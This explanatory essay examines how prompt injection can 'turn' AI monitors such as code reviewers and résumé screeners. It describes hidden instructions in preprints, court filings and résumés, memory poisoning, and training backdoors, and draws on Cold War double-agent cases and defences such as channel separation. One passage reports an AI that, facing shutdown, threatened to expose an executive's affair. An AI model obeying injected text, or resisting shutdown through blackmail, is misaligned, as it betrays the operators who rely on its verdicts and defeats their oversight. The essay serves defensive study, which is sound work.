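# Verifying the loyalty of an AI monitor that reads adversarial inputs

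## What it means for an AI monitor to be turned by what it reads

An AI monitor is a model that reads material produced by people or other models and gives a verdict, such as safe or unsafe, accept or decline. Employers use such models to sort job applications, and some academic referees use them to review papers. Much of the material comes from people with a stake in the verdict, and a few of them write text meant to manipulate it. A monitor is "turned" when its verdicts follow that text instead of its operator's instructions. Intelligence services use the same word for a spy who secretly serves the other side. A monitor's loyalty means only that its verdicts still follow the operator's instructions, and implies nothing about feelings or motives.

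Intelligence services know this problem well from their human agents, people who spy for a service without being on its staff. An agent often has to meet the enemy to be useful, and he may change sides at any of those meetings, so services developed checks to find out whether he had. It is unclear how many of those checks would work on a model. That depends a good deal on what exactly happens when hostile text compromises a monitor.

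A software company might use a model to review changes to its code. For each change, the model receives the company's instructions (what counts as a fault and what to do about it), the changed lines, the comments programmers leave for one another in the code, and a short description of the change. The model approves or rejects the change, and approved changes go into the product. Most contributors are honest, but one wants to slip in a flaw, and he can write whatever he likes in the comments.

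### Instructions and material in one stream

A language model takes in a sequence of text and computes a likely continuation. The company's instructions and the contributor's comments are both part of that sequence. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual input as a prompt that combines an instruction with data. When the data comes from outside, whoever wrote it can include text that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. A Connecticut judge, quoted at length in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026), wrote that the aim is for the system to treat the inserted command "as though it had come from the system's operator".

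Developers commonly label each message to a model with a role, which separates their own directions from what users write and from content the application fetches. Akdemir and Levy describe this scheme in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a 2025 paper from the jobs site Indeed. But the labels reach the model in the same sequence as the rest of the text, and the model gives the developer's messages more weight because it was trained to. That training often has a strong effect, but it can fail. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge quoted on Techdirt's *Prompt injection* page, warned other judges in 2025 that a tool summarising a brief reads all the text in the file, including text people can't see, and may mistake a litigant's hidden directions for the court's own.

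Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin call the failure contextual blindness. They say current models do not reliably separate the content they evaluate from control text embedded in it. The trade publication Search Engine Journal, which reported their study in 2026, adds that no patch will help, because this is how such models process input. That seems right about the architecture but too pessimistic about behaviour, since training and careful set-up can greatly reduce how often models fail in this way.

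### Hidden text in papers, court filings and job applications

The first cases to draw wide attention came from science. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia searched English-language preprints, which are manuscripts not yet peer reviewed, and found hidden text addressed to AI reviewers in 17 of them. The lead authors belonged to 14 institutions in eight countries. The AI Incident Database keeps the original report as *Positive review only* (2025). Zhicheng Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) raised the count to 18 and sorted the texts by type, from one-line commands to long lists of supposed review criteria. Some of the manuscripts' authors replied that they had set a trap for referees who delegated their reviews to AI. Lin did not accept this, because a trap would not need to ask for praise and the hidden texts consistently served the people who wrote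 them.

In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer, suing a bariatric surgery group in Connecticut, filed motions containing tiny white type that told any AI system reading them to side with him. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, report that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the docket on paper. The plaintiff kept hiding messages after the court warned him, and the judge took away his permission to file electronically. Bush and Gray believe that this decision, issued on 6 August, is the first in the United States to punish prompt injection aimed at a court. The plaintiff told the news site 404 Media that he had been auditing the court's systems, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them*. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text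 did not affect any ruling.

Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting firm hireEZ, the oldest from 2019, for deliberately hidden text. Their detector looks for text that a machine can extract but a person cannot see, then uses a language model to classify whether the hiding was deliberate. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 per cent. They call this a conservative lower bound, which is more than their validation supports. Manual checks put the detector's precision at 86 per cent, so roughly one flag in seven is false. They also inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had both passed and found no hidden text, but a sample of that size cannot rule out hidden text in 2 or 3 per cent of passed résumés, which would be more than the detector flagged. A fair estimate is around 1 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

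The content of the hidden text matters more here than how common it was. Over 90 per cent of it contained no instructions. Applicants had planted lists of skills or made-up experience, and some had done so in 2019, before employers screened with language models, presumably to fool keyword searches.

### Exposure, recognition and obedience

A monitor is turned only when it obeys hostile text, meaning that it does what the text demands. For example, an AI code reviewer might approve a change that it would otherwise have rejected. Exposure, in which the text reaches the monitor, and recognition, in which the monitor identifies the text as attempted manipulation, are not enough. Reports of incidents tend to conflate these three events, but a verifier has to distinguish them.

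At least on the court's side, no AI was exposed to the Connecticut filing. The preprints and résumés contained hidden text meant for AI readers, but nobody knows how many of them an AI read. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* relayed a 2025 comment from Nature that it was unclear how often AI reviewers acted on the hidden text.

Experiments have since given very different answers. Torrielli's group put hidden instructions into 100 real papers and ran them through ChatGPT and Gemini, collecting 42,000 outputs. Search Engine Journal reports that text meant to steer the review towards praise succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time on both systems. Akdemir and Levy found that an operator could reduce the success rate to zero. Their application gives a résumé one of five labels for each of an employer's criteria, and the lowest label means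 that the résumé contains no evidence for that criterion. They tested ten hidden texts, one at a time, on five OpenAI models with 24 ways of arranging and guarding the prompt, and counted an attack as successful if it reduced the share of lowest labels. The reasoning model o4-mini resisted all ten without help, and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini did so once the developers added explicit warnings and a suitable layout.

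The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups used different models, hidden texts and tasks. One group asked for whole reviews, and the other asked for a label from a short list. Whether a model obeys hidden text depends on the model, its instructions and the text itself. If a company's code reviewer passed a test on Indeed's ten strings, the company would know only that the reviewer resists those ten strings.

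Models have also obeyed hidden text in ordinary use. To catch referees who used AI after agreeing not to, the organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave referees PDF files containing text that a model would read but people could not see. If a referee gave the file to a chatbot and the model obeyed the text, the resulting review gave the referee away. *AI's latest casualty* puts the number of referees caught at 506. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' own announcement (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), reports that they rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because 398 referees broke the rules. In each case a model followed text inside the document it was supposed to assess, and the person who had asked for the review apparently failed to notice. The organisers' purpose was benign, but the mechanism was the same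 as in a hostile injection. These counts leave out models that read the text and ignored it, so they don't show how often models obey such text.

Recognition is harder to observe, because a code reviewer, for example, may disregard a hostile comment without mentioning it. Techdirt reports that when lawyers tried hidden text on several AI models, some quickly pointed it out and others did not. General-purpose detectors have done badly on real résumés, where a hidden list of skills looks like any other. Of three that Zhang and colleagues tried, two caught 7 and 5 per cent of the planted text, and the third flagged nearly everything.

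Finding hidden text also does not settle who wrote it. A referee named Auer told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*) that he had converted a paper under review into a Word document, seen hidden prompts and rejected the paper, assuming that its authors were cheating. He withdrew the objection after finding prompts in a second paper and a discussion of them on Reddit. The organisers of the conference, NeurIPS, had inserted the prompts. Recognising an attack can also leave the operator without a verdict. When Akdemir and Levy explicitly told o4-mini that a résumé contained an attack, the model sometimes refused to produce any output.

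A monitor can reach a wrong verdict without being turned, while doing exactly what its operator asked. A screening model that credits a hidden list of false skills in a job application is deceived, like an honest human agent who passes on a forged document. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of manipulation in scholarly publishing, describes manuscripts with no real experiments behind them that won favourable assessments from AI reviewers. It also describes rewrites that raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points without changing the science. These rewrites contained no commands or lies, but the AI reviewers favoured their style.

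Whether a monitor has been deceived or turned depends on its operator's instructions. Suppose a monitor reviews code for a company, and a contributor's comment in the code falsely claims that the security team has already checked a function. If the company told the monitor to treat comments as information, a monitor that believes the claim has been deceived. If the company told it to judge the code alone, a monitor that approves the function because of the comment has followed the contributor instead of the company and has been turned. Better evidence helps a deceived monitor, but everything a turned monitor reports afterwards is suspect, including any assurance that nothing is wrong.

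### Corruption that happens earlier, in training

An adversary might instead tamper with the model before deployment. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such attacks into sabotage, which degrades a model's abilities, and subversion, which builds in behaviour that serves the attacker. Subversion can be as crude as a political slant. It can also be a backdoor, where a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour. The paper cites Anthropic researchers who found that 250 malicious training documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The most extreme form is a "secret loyalty", where a model would scheme for the attacker in every situation, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time were not yet capable of this.

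Corruption of this kind is in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so every copy has it in every session before reading anything. A monitor turned by a document still has sound weights, and its old behaviour returns if the company starts a new session without the document. A backdoor can look the same from outside, because a phrase in the submission also flips the verdict, and telling the two apart may require examining the training data as well as the submission.

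If a planted instruction reaches an assistant's memory, it can influence later sessions even though the model's weights haven't changed. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft's security researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 attempts by 31 companies to plant lasting instructions in AI assistants. A button offered to summarise a web page, but the request it sent also contained a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A code reviewer that kept notes from one submission to the next would be vulnerable to the same attack.

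### The case for treating this as counterintelligence

Intelligence services have terms for the human version of this problem. A case officer is the staff member who directs a human agent. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Braat and de Jong, 2022) uses "double agent" for someone who works as an agent for one service while reporting and being loyal to another. The article follows "M.", who dealt with East Germany's Ministry of State Security from the 1960s to the 1990s on behalf of the Dutch security service and later the CIA. At every meeting, the East German officers would have been looking for signs that someone else controlled him. A dangle is a person whom a service sends to volunteer to the enemy while keeping him under its own control. Asset validation is the continued testing of whether a human agent is genuine and uncontrolled. Services keep testing because an agent's loyalty can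 change and because a good double agent passes many tests. Morris Childs, for example, worked for the FBI against the KGB and made 52 trips behind the Iron Curtain in the 1960s and 1970s, and the KGB interrogated him harshly on several occasions.

*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, by the intelligence scholar Graves (2026), makes the most direct argument for applying counterintelligence experience to AI. The argument depends on an AI's position within an institution and needs no theory of machine motives. A trusted party has legitimate access, it may use that access in ways the institution did not authorise, and the institution cannot easily see inside it. Her human cases are meant to show how routine assurance fails. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades, and it took evidence from a Russian source to expose him. Aldrich Ames passed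 polygraphs at the CIA while living far beyond his visible means. In both cases, as Graves reads them, a subject who understood the assurance system could influence what it detected. Her closest parallel is Kim Philby, who rose to head the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6, because he worked at the point where information is turned into judgment. A code reviewer holds a similar position on a smaller scale. Graves recommends that agencies recheck their models periodically and assess the damage when one proves unreliable.

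*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) approaches AI from personnel security, the practice of managing risks from trusted staff. It defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observes that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". Cases of human insiders vary in how deliberate the harm was, how far an outsider directed it, how well the insider hid it, when it began, and what access and competence the insider had. Martin and Mercer think all six variables make sense for AI. Outside direction and timing fit the turned monitor best, since one of the paper's examples of a system that goes bad after deployment is one into which an outsider injects prompts. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memo by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), notes that the official US definition of insider threat covers harm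 done "wittingly or unwittingly", so a code reviewer can meet it without anyone having to show that it meant harm.

Graves excludes ordinary failures from counterintelligence. She treats invented answers as accuracy problems, failed benchmarks as performance problems, and flaws in the surrounding software as cybersecurity problems. For her, the counterintelligence question arises when a system has trusted access, some discretion and enough influence to shape what the institution believes, while its own process is hard to inspect. Her leading example is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, facing shutdown, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. This does not quite match a monitor turned by what it reads, because no outside party had written text to cause the threat, but her argument covers hostile documents by extension.

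Martin and Mercer warn against anthropomorphism but hold that the right kind can suggest hypotheses. They concede that none of the usual checks on a human applicant (identity papers, criminal record, work history, debts) has a direct equivalent for an AI system, and that "benign intentions", a standard mark of a trustworthy person, are harder to define when training data and instructions shape what the system does. They also call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both humans and AI. This is their most serious admission for anyone hoping to borrow vetting methods from intelligence agencies, because a check can stay in customary use for decades without anyone showing that it works on people. Pistillo and colleagues add that misbehaviour in contrived tests need not carry over to deployment. Yet they also call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind,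 which is too strong a claim for monitors.

### Where a monitor differs from a human agent

The plainest difference between a model and a human agent is motive. As Graves notes, models do not betray for money, ideology, coercion or ego. Managing those motives is a large part of handling human agents. Braat and de Jong describe American and Dutch services confiscating what the enemy pays their double agents, so that a better offer cannot tempt them, and show how much M. wanted trust and gratitude from the officers who ran him. An AI code reviewer has no bank account, creed or family to threaten, so it lacks both the signs that might expose a bribed agent and the motives a case officer would use to keep one loyal. Models can still be influenced, however. Martin and Mercer point out that flattery and politeness can change what models produce, through mechanisms that researchers understand less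 well than human weakness.

A human agent who changes sides usually stays changed for a while. An AI monitor without memory starts afresh with each submission, so a hostile comment may turn it for that submission only. This limits the damage, but it also weakens any check that relies on a track record, because a thousand correct verdicts on honest submissions are little evidence of how the monitor will judge one that contains a hostile comment.

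The company may run a hundred instances of its reviewer, and since all of them have the same weights, a text that turns one will probably turn the rest. Having a second instance check the first therefore adds little protection. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a similar failure in training, where attackers corrupt one popular coding model and through it reach software across a whole economy. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, which helps to the extent that those models fail on different texts.

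An adversary with access to the same model as the company can also try one text after another until something works, whereas an intelligence service could never practise on a duplicate of the person it hoped to recruit. Zhang and colleagues note that research on prompt injection already includes text tailored to a specific model. How much this matters depends on the adversary's access. The job applicants in their study presumably knew that automated screening was common, but they could not see or query the system that would read their applications.

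However, the owner of a monitor can do things that no case officer could. The owner can pause the model, copy it, question the copies and study its internal activity, which tools such as one from Anthropic now partly translate into words. Graves takes this as a reason to hold institutions to a higher standard of inspection than they could meet with people. Martin and Mercer reckon that a thorough evaluation of a model might take a day, given the resources, while a sound judgment of a person takes far longer. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a shorter piece by the same two writers, nevertheless predicts that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, since they can absorb more information about how to avoid detection. That concern applies to a model with aims of its own. A reviewer turned by a comment carries no secret from one session to the next, and any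 concealment comes from the contributor.

The company cannot tell from one approval whether the reviewer obeyed a hostile comment, because the reviewer might have approved the change anyway. The company's simplest and most useful check is to delete the comment, submit the same code again and compare the verdicts. A single changed verdict is weak evidence, since models vary from run to run. Akdemir and Levy saw their results shift on identical inputs even with the settings fixed, and recomputed their baseline for every experiment. So the company needs to run both versions many times and compare approval rates. But somebody first has to suspect the comment, and if the hostile text looks like ordinary code and remarks, the company does not know what to delete.

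## Checking how a source arrived and who controls contact with it

A case officer assessing a new volunteer has much the same difficulty as the company with its suspect comments. A false volunteer may say nothing that sounds wrong, so the officer cannot identify him just by listening. Intelligence services therefore begin by asking how the source arrived and who decides when and how the two sides communicate. These questions are easy to ask and often useful, but an opponent who knows them can prepare for them. The CIA discovered this with a KGB officer it ran from 1987 to 1990 under the codename GTPROLOGUE.

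### What a service asks about a volunteer

In 1962 the CIA's in-house journal published a guide for officers deciding whether to take on someone who already worked for an enemy service. Begoum, in *Observations on the Double Agent*, gave them four questions to settle:

- *Has he told you everything?* The most dangerous omissions are earlier ties to intelligence services and a second, hidden line of communication with the enemy.
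- *Does he have "stayability"?* He must be able to keep his access to the enemy service and withstand the strain of a double life.
- *Does the adversary trust him?* Signs of trust include a senior case officer, good communications equipment and serious training.
- *Can you control his communications both ways?* This covers his contact with the enemy as well as his contact with you.

A bad answer to one or two of these questions did not rule a candidate out, but he then had to offer something exceptional. Begoum wanted officers to make the first checks quickly, since "it is not possible to un-recruit a man".

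The fourth question matters most for what follows. Begoum defines control as a case officer's capacity to start, change or stop an agent's actions by using leverage over him or letting him know it exists. Complete physical control is rare in peacetime, so a service depends heavily on communications, because whoever controls an agent's messages controls much of what he can do.

In hostile territory the enemy usually has that advantage, and an officer can seldom meet his source for long. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) quotes Paul Redmond, a former CIA chief of counterintelligence, on the remaining ways to check a source. A service can ask a spy it has inside the other service, judge the value of what the source reports, look for other sources that corroborate it, and study how the case began. Redmond knew the problem firsthand because he was deputy head of the CIA's Soviet division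 when GTPROLOGUE volunteered.

### The GTPROLOGUE case

In June 1985 Aldrich Ames sold the KGB the identities of more than a dozen Soviets secretly working for the United States. Over the rest of that year and the next, the CIA learned in bursts that it was losing its sources, but did not know why. The KGB supplied explanations to keep suspicion away from Ames. One was that it had broken into the CIA's Moscow station by technical means. Another was that its domestic counterintelligence arm, the Second Chief Directorate, had caught the spies through brilliant surveillance, helped by careless CIA officers.

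The KGB chose Aleksandr Zhomov to deliver the second story. He was 32, had ten years' service, spoke near-native English and supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. Orleans pieced the case together from memoirs and histories because the official files remain secret, and the published accounts sometimes contradict one another.

One night in May 1987, Zhomov passed documents to Jack Downing, the CIA's chief in Moscow, in the last carriage of the Red Arrow sleeper from Moscow to Leningrad. They included recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, and a long note. In the note, Zhomov described his job accurately but withheld his name. He wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system and that his marriage was failing. He said he would spy for the CIA because he wanted to leave for America.

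The note also set out how the two men would communicate. Each Friday evening Downing was to drive to a restaurant or cinema on Zhomov's list and leave his car unlocked with his briefcase inside. Zhomov would put documents in the briefcase, and could claim to be searching it for diplomatic mail. Downing could reply in a specially marked envelope. They could also exchange papers in passing on the train. Zhomov alone decided which Fridays to use, and he came about once a month.

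The plan gave the KGB the control that Begoum had told officers to seek for themselves. Downing could never question Zhomov at length, and Zhomov had a ready excuse for refusing any other meeting, since he could not expect to evade his own surveillance teams. The plan also protected the KGB by giving Zhomov little opportunity to defect for real. Orleans points out that the KGB's own foreign intelligence officers would have recognised the approach as a dangle, because an immediate offer to spy with a complete contact plan was one of the signs they looked for.

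Zhomov then passed feed material, which is information that a service lets its double agent hand over to build trust or to deceive. In June he warned that the KGB was about to send the Moscow station a series of false volunteers to keep it busy. They arrived over about five months, starting in July, and matched his descriptions. He also provided an accurate list of the sources the CIA had lost in 1985 and 1986, with the fate of each, and attributed every loss to the Second Chief Directorate's skill and the CIA's mistakes. The CIA knew the volunteers were false but accepted them because turning them away might have drawn suspicion onto Zhomov. They soon took up most of the station's time.

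Everything in this material was true except the explanation. Orleans regards the material as highly sensitive by the KGB's standards, and the campaign of false volunteers as costly to run. But the material revealed no secret that the KGB still needed, because the KGB had sent the volunteers for Zhomov to expose and had already arrested the spies on his list. Two of Redmond's methods, assessing the value of the reporting and corroborating it, wrongly favoured Zhomov because the KGB had produced both the report and the events that confirmed it.

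Burton Gerber, who headed the Soviet division, and Redmond were suspicious from the start. They took Zhomov on because they expected to gain either way. A genuine volunteer would be valuable, and a false one's reporting would show what the KGB wanted to mislead them about. This was good reasoning, but someone had to draw conclusions from the false reporting. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) found no sign that investigators who recognised a KGB ploy came any closer to concluding that the KGB was protecting a spy inside the CIA. The most elaborate ploy it describes was carried out by an unnamed officer who was almost certainly Zhomov. It dates the operation to June 1988, but Orleans finds more support for May 1987.

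After the first months Zhomov reported little that would have hurt the KGB. He answered test questions vaguely or implausibly, or said he was saving his best material until the CIA got him out of the Soviet Union. Counterintelligence officers wanted to press him, but some of the division's leaders feared that sharp questions would "make him mad". By April 1990 the five people at headquarters with access to the case were holding informal polls after each exchange. In about half of these polls a majority judged him genuine, though he never was.

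They had some outside evidence by then. Sergey Papushin, a former officer of the Second Chief Directorate, had defected in New Jersey in November 1989 and recognised Zhomov from a photograph. He did not know about the operation, but he described his old colleague as happily married and devoted to his daughter.

Finally the CIA set Zhomov a test that required him to act. It offered to smuggle him out in July 1990, through Estonia and then by ferry to Helsinki, on an altered American passport. He agreed, supplied photographs and received the passport through a hiding place in Moscow, but he never arrived. On 14 July the new Moscow chief, Mike Cline, took the Red Arrow train to Leningrad with his wife, and a man who may have been Zhomov slipped her an angry note saying that the false identity was too dangerous and that he would have to lie low. In Leningrad the couple noticed unusually heavy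 surveillance, and Zhomov was plainly visible among the watchers.

A genuine officer might also have lost his nerve and missed the ferry, so the division's leaders relied on the note and the surveillance together when they concluded that the KGB had controlled Zhomov all along. His later career supports their conclusion. Milt Bearden, who had succeeded Gerber and recommended the escape attempt, met Zhomov in Moscow years later and described him in the Los Angeles Times' *No Letup in Search for ‘the 4th Man’* (2003) as Moscow's chief spy hunter. However, the attempt also revealed one of the CIA's escape routes to the KGB.

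### How much the warning signs were worth

Orleans lists signs that the CIA could have noticed before the escape attempt, and cautions that some signs of a false source also appear in genuine cases. Most of the signs on the list could have appeared in a genuine case.

| Warning sign | What happened | Could a genuine source have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reporting | Zhomov claimed only occasional access to things his post should have put within easy reach | Yes, if he was frightened or rationing his material |
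| Evasive answers | He put off hard questions until after his escape | Yes, to make sure the CIA kept its promise |
| Control of contact | He set the times and methods, and never sat for a long interview | Yes, almost any officer in his post would have insisted on this |
| Convenient timing | He offered an answer to the CIA's most urgent question | Yes, an officer in that department would have known about the arrests |
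| KGB blunders | Careless handling exposed two of the false volunteers, although Zhomov portrayed his service as superb | Yes, capable services also make mistakes |
| Weak motive | Papushin contradicted the story of the failing marriage, and Zhomov never asked when he could leave | Possibly, but this is much harder to explain |

The six signs are weaker evidence than six independent signs would be, because limited reporting, evasive answers and control of contact could all have had the same innocent cause. A KGB officer in Moscow had good reason to be careful. Orleans also chose the six signs already knowing the outcome. The article doesn't count how often genuine Soviet sources behaved the same way, which one would need to know to judge how much weight each sign deserves.

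Zhomov's stated motive was weak. He claimed to want a new life in America but showed no interest in when it would begin, and someone outside the KGB's control contradicted what he said about his marriage to explain why he wanted to leave. A real defector could lie about his marriage, but it would be stranger for him to take such risks to escape and never ask about the date.

Zhomov's control of contact weakened the CIA's other checks on him. Every question reached him through a channel the KGB controlled, his superiors had weeks to compose each answer, and nobody could watch his face as he gave it. His control hardly helped the CIA decide whether he was genuine, because a real volunteer in his position would have demanded nearly the same arrangement. A verifier should still ask about control early, to find out how far to trust later tests.

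### How the staff-officer rule helped the KGB

Zhomov's position as a KGB staff officer reassured many people at the CIA, because they believed that the KGB never used staff officers as dangles.

The belief came from a study Gerber wrote in 1971, when he was a case officer. He reviewed Soviet sources and volunteers whom the CIA had dismissed as KGB plants under James Angleton, its deeply suspicious counterintelligence chief, and concluded that most had probably been genuine. He also found that the KGB had not dangled a staff officer in any of these cases, for fear that he might defect. Over time the division turned this finding into a rule of thumb, and FBI agents separately developed a similar one. Orleans finds no evidence that Gerber offered it as a guarantee.

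Ames had held several posts in the division and knew how his colleagues thought. He first sold the KGB the names of false volunteers whom the CIA had already spotted, which showed the KGB what kind of dangle failed. Later he coached his handlers on how to make better ones. Orleans considers it probable that he told them about the staff-officer rule, but this is an inference from his postings and coaching, as no published document records such a conversation. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who defected to the Soviet Union in 1985, may have given similar advice.

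The KGB had avoided using staff officers because it might lose one, along with everything he knew. That risk was much smaller in Moscow, where the contact plan let the KGB watch Zhomov and also prevented the CIA from testing him. The CIA had treated the KGB's past practice as a fixed rule. If the KGB knew this, it had a strong reason to send a staff officer, the sort of person the CIA would least suspect. Begoum had warned a quarter of a century earlier that the Soviets would sacrifice valuable information to make an important double agent credible, and a service willing to do that might also risk an officer.

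The operation also harmed Sergey Fedorenko, who had nothing to do with it. He was a former academic whom the Soviet authorities had allowed to leave, and he had volunteered to help the CIA. In 1989 the agency discarded his reporting as possibly KGB-controlled, apparently because of what Zhomov had said about dangles. Fedorenko was genuine, and Ames was one of the few at the CIA to object. The KGB may have been testing Ames through the same operation. The CIA trusted Zhomov about dangles because he had correctly identified volunteers whom the KGB had sent for him to identify, so his record could not show whether he would be right about anyone else.

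### Who controls what an AI monitor reads

Two of Begoum's questions have little meaning for the software company's code reviewer. A model that starts afresh with each submission needs no stamina, and no enemy service has to trust it. The questions about hidden channels and control of communications still apply, but the company is in a much stronger position than the CIA was. Downing had to accept Zhomov's terms or lose the source, while the company designs its own review process and can refuse submissions that do not fit it.

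The company should start by finding out who chose the text. It normally knows which account submitted a change, but the account holder may not have written everything in it. An honest contributor who copies in a file from elsewhere also copies anything its author wrote for AI readers. Begoum called the unwitting double agent "an extremely rare bird", because deceiving a man about which side he serves takes great skill. Contributors probably pass on hostile text unknowingly far more often, since doing so requires no skill. A contributor's good record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If the company reviews long-standing accounts more lightly, it also creates a staff-officer rule of its own, and any attacker who learns of it will want to work through such an account.

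Next, the company should check that its staff can see the same text as the model. Hidden text in the preprints and the Connecticut court filing let its writers address AI readers in a way people would not normally notice. This is the closest equivalent to Begoum's hidden channel, and the company can close it fairly easily by showing a human reviewer the extracted text instead of the formatted page.

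The contributor also usually decides much of what the reviewer sees and in what order. He chooses which files to change, writes the description that introduces them, and can submit his work as one large change or several small ones. The company can take back some of this control by selecting the surrounding code itself and having the model judge the code without comments or description before it judges the full submission. If the model repeatedly rejects the bare code and approves the commented version, a person should look at the comments. This is the same test as deleting a suspect comment and rerunning the review, but the company runs it every time, whether or not anyone is suspicious.

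This would take more computing time and send some honest work to human review, since a good comment can explain code that looks wrong without it. It would also miss hostile text that the company cannot remove without breaking the program. It still seems one of the better uses of the counterintelligence experience, because it lets the company see the submission in a form the contributor did not choose.

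Control "both ways" also covers what the reviewer produces. If it writes a free-form report, a hostile comment may influence the wording, and the next reader, whether a person or another model, will take that wording as the company's own assessment. The company can prevent this by limiting the reviewer to "approve" or "reject" and a list of line numbers. This fixed format protects whoever reads the verdict, but it does little to make the verdict correct, and an approval is all the hostile contributor wants. The format also deprives human staff of an explanation in which they might have noticed something odd.

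Finally, the company should check what else a submission can affect besides the verdict. If the reviewer keeps notes between submissions, a comment in one may affect its judgment of the next contributor's work, much as Zhomov's reports affected Fedorenko. If it can run commands or edit files, a hostile comment may do harm before anyone reads the verdict. The company can clear the model's memory after every review and allow it only to return a verdict, but then the reviewer can't learn the codebase or run its own tests, which matters for a large project. A sensible compromise would be to have staff write the notes and to run the tests in a separate system that doesn't accept commands from the reviewer.

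These arrangements determine how much a hostile text can do and how much the company can learn from its later tests, but they don't show whether a monitor has been turned or has stayed loyal. Honest contributors also write their own comments, just as a genuine KGB volunteer would have dictated his own contact plan.

### Separating instructions from data

The model reads the submission in the same stream as its instructions, however carefully the company arranges its material. Much research tries to separate the two more firmly. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the ideal as a model that can learn from untrusted text without letting that text change its goals or permissions. The survey rates markers between sections, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice, but not a hard boundary. They can still be worth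 having, as Indeed's tests on résumés showed.

Current designs limit what any such method can achieve. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it, and it treats instructions and data the same way. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such a model unless something enforces a separation between the two. The paper compares this with ordinary computers, which store programs and data in shared memory. Engineers made those machines safer by combining protections in the hardware, the running software and the programming languages, since each one fixed only some of the vulnerabilities. The proof rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often a well-defended model will fail, which the company needs to know.

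Some researchers retrain the model, as in StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) considers the idea strong but notes that it requires retraining and a modified interface, which may be impractical for a company that rents a closed model from a vendor. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of AI résumé screening, calls this kind of training the strongest available evidence that separate channels work. It examines how much separation a developer can achieve in the surrounding application without training. It also cites work that casts doubt on using a second language model to detect injections, since the detector can fall for the same instructions.

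*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) sets a sensible standard for judging these defences. It assumes that the attacker knows the legitimate instruction, the format of the prompt and the details of the defence, but cannot change any of them. The CIA's staff-officer rule would have failed that standard because the KGB could exploit the rule as soon as it knew about it.

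*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that requires no retraining. It converts untrusted material into a small set of restricted data types before the material reaches the part of the system that needs protection. A number or a choice from a fixed list, for instance, has no room for a sentence of instructions. The paper reports that, in several case studies, the method systematically prevented injection attacks while the systems kept "strong, non-trivial utility". This wording implies that the systems lost some usefulness, which is inherent in the method because anything that does not fit a permitted type is blocked.

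The company could adapt this by splitting its reviewer into two models. The first would read the submission and fill in a form recording whether the change affects the login system, whether it sends data over the network, and how many safety checks it removes. The second would decide using the form and the company's rules. It would never see the contributor's comments, so it could not follow instructions in them. But most of what makes a code review useful is hard to fit on a form, and a subtle flaw may consist of several lines that are each harmless alone.

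Data types also have a weakness specific to monitors. They help most when hostile text might make a system do something new, such as sending a file to a stranger. But a hostile contributor only needs a code reviewer to give one of its ordinary answers where that answer is wrong, and the model that fills in the form still has to read his comments. The company can use conventional software for the entries that need only counting or matching, because comments can't make such a program miscount. For the entries that need judgment, a hostile comment may still lead the first model to enter "no" where the true answer is "yes", and the second model couldn't tell.

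## Secret signs that the sender is under enemy control

A company that can't keep hostile text away from its AI monitor would want to know when an attacker has used that text to take control of it. In the Second World War, intelligence services had a similar problem with their radio operators in occupied Europe. Listeners in Britain received only coded Morse, so anyone with an operator's set, code and timetable could impersonate him. Services therefore gave operators a security check, a secret mark to include in every message as long as they were free. If the mark was missing, the enemy had probably captured the sender.

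### One check to surrender and one to keep

An agent's security check was usually a deliberate mistake. Huub Lauwers worked in the Netherlands for the Special Operations Executive, the British organisation that armed and directed resistance groups. According to TracesOfWar's online history *England game*, he had to make an error in each message at the 16th character or a multiple of 16, such as the 32nd. To anyone who didn't know about the check, this looked like a slip made while coding in a hurry. His instructors had told him that if the Germans caught him he could, after a while, agree to transmit for them, provided he left out the check. The Germans would then have a reason to keep him alive, and London would know he had been caught and could send false information back.

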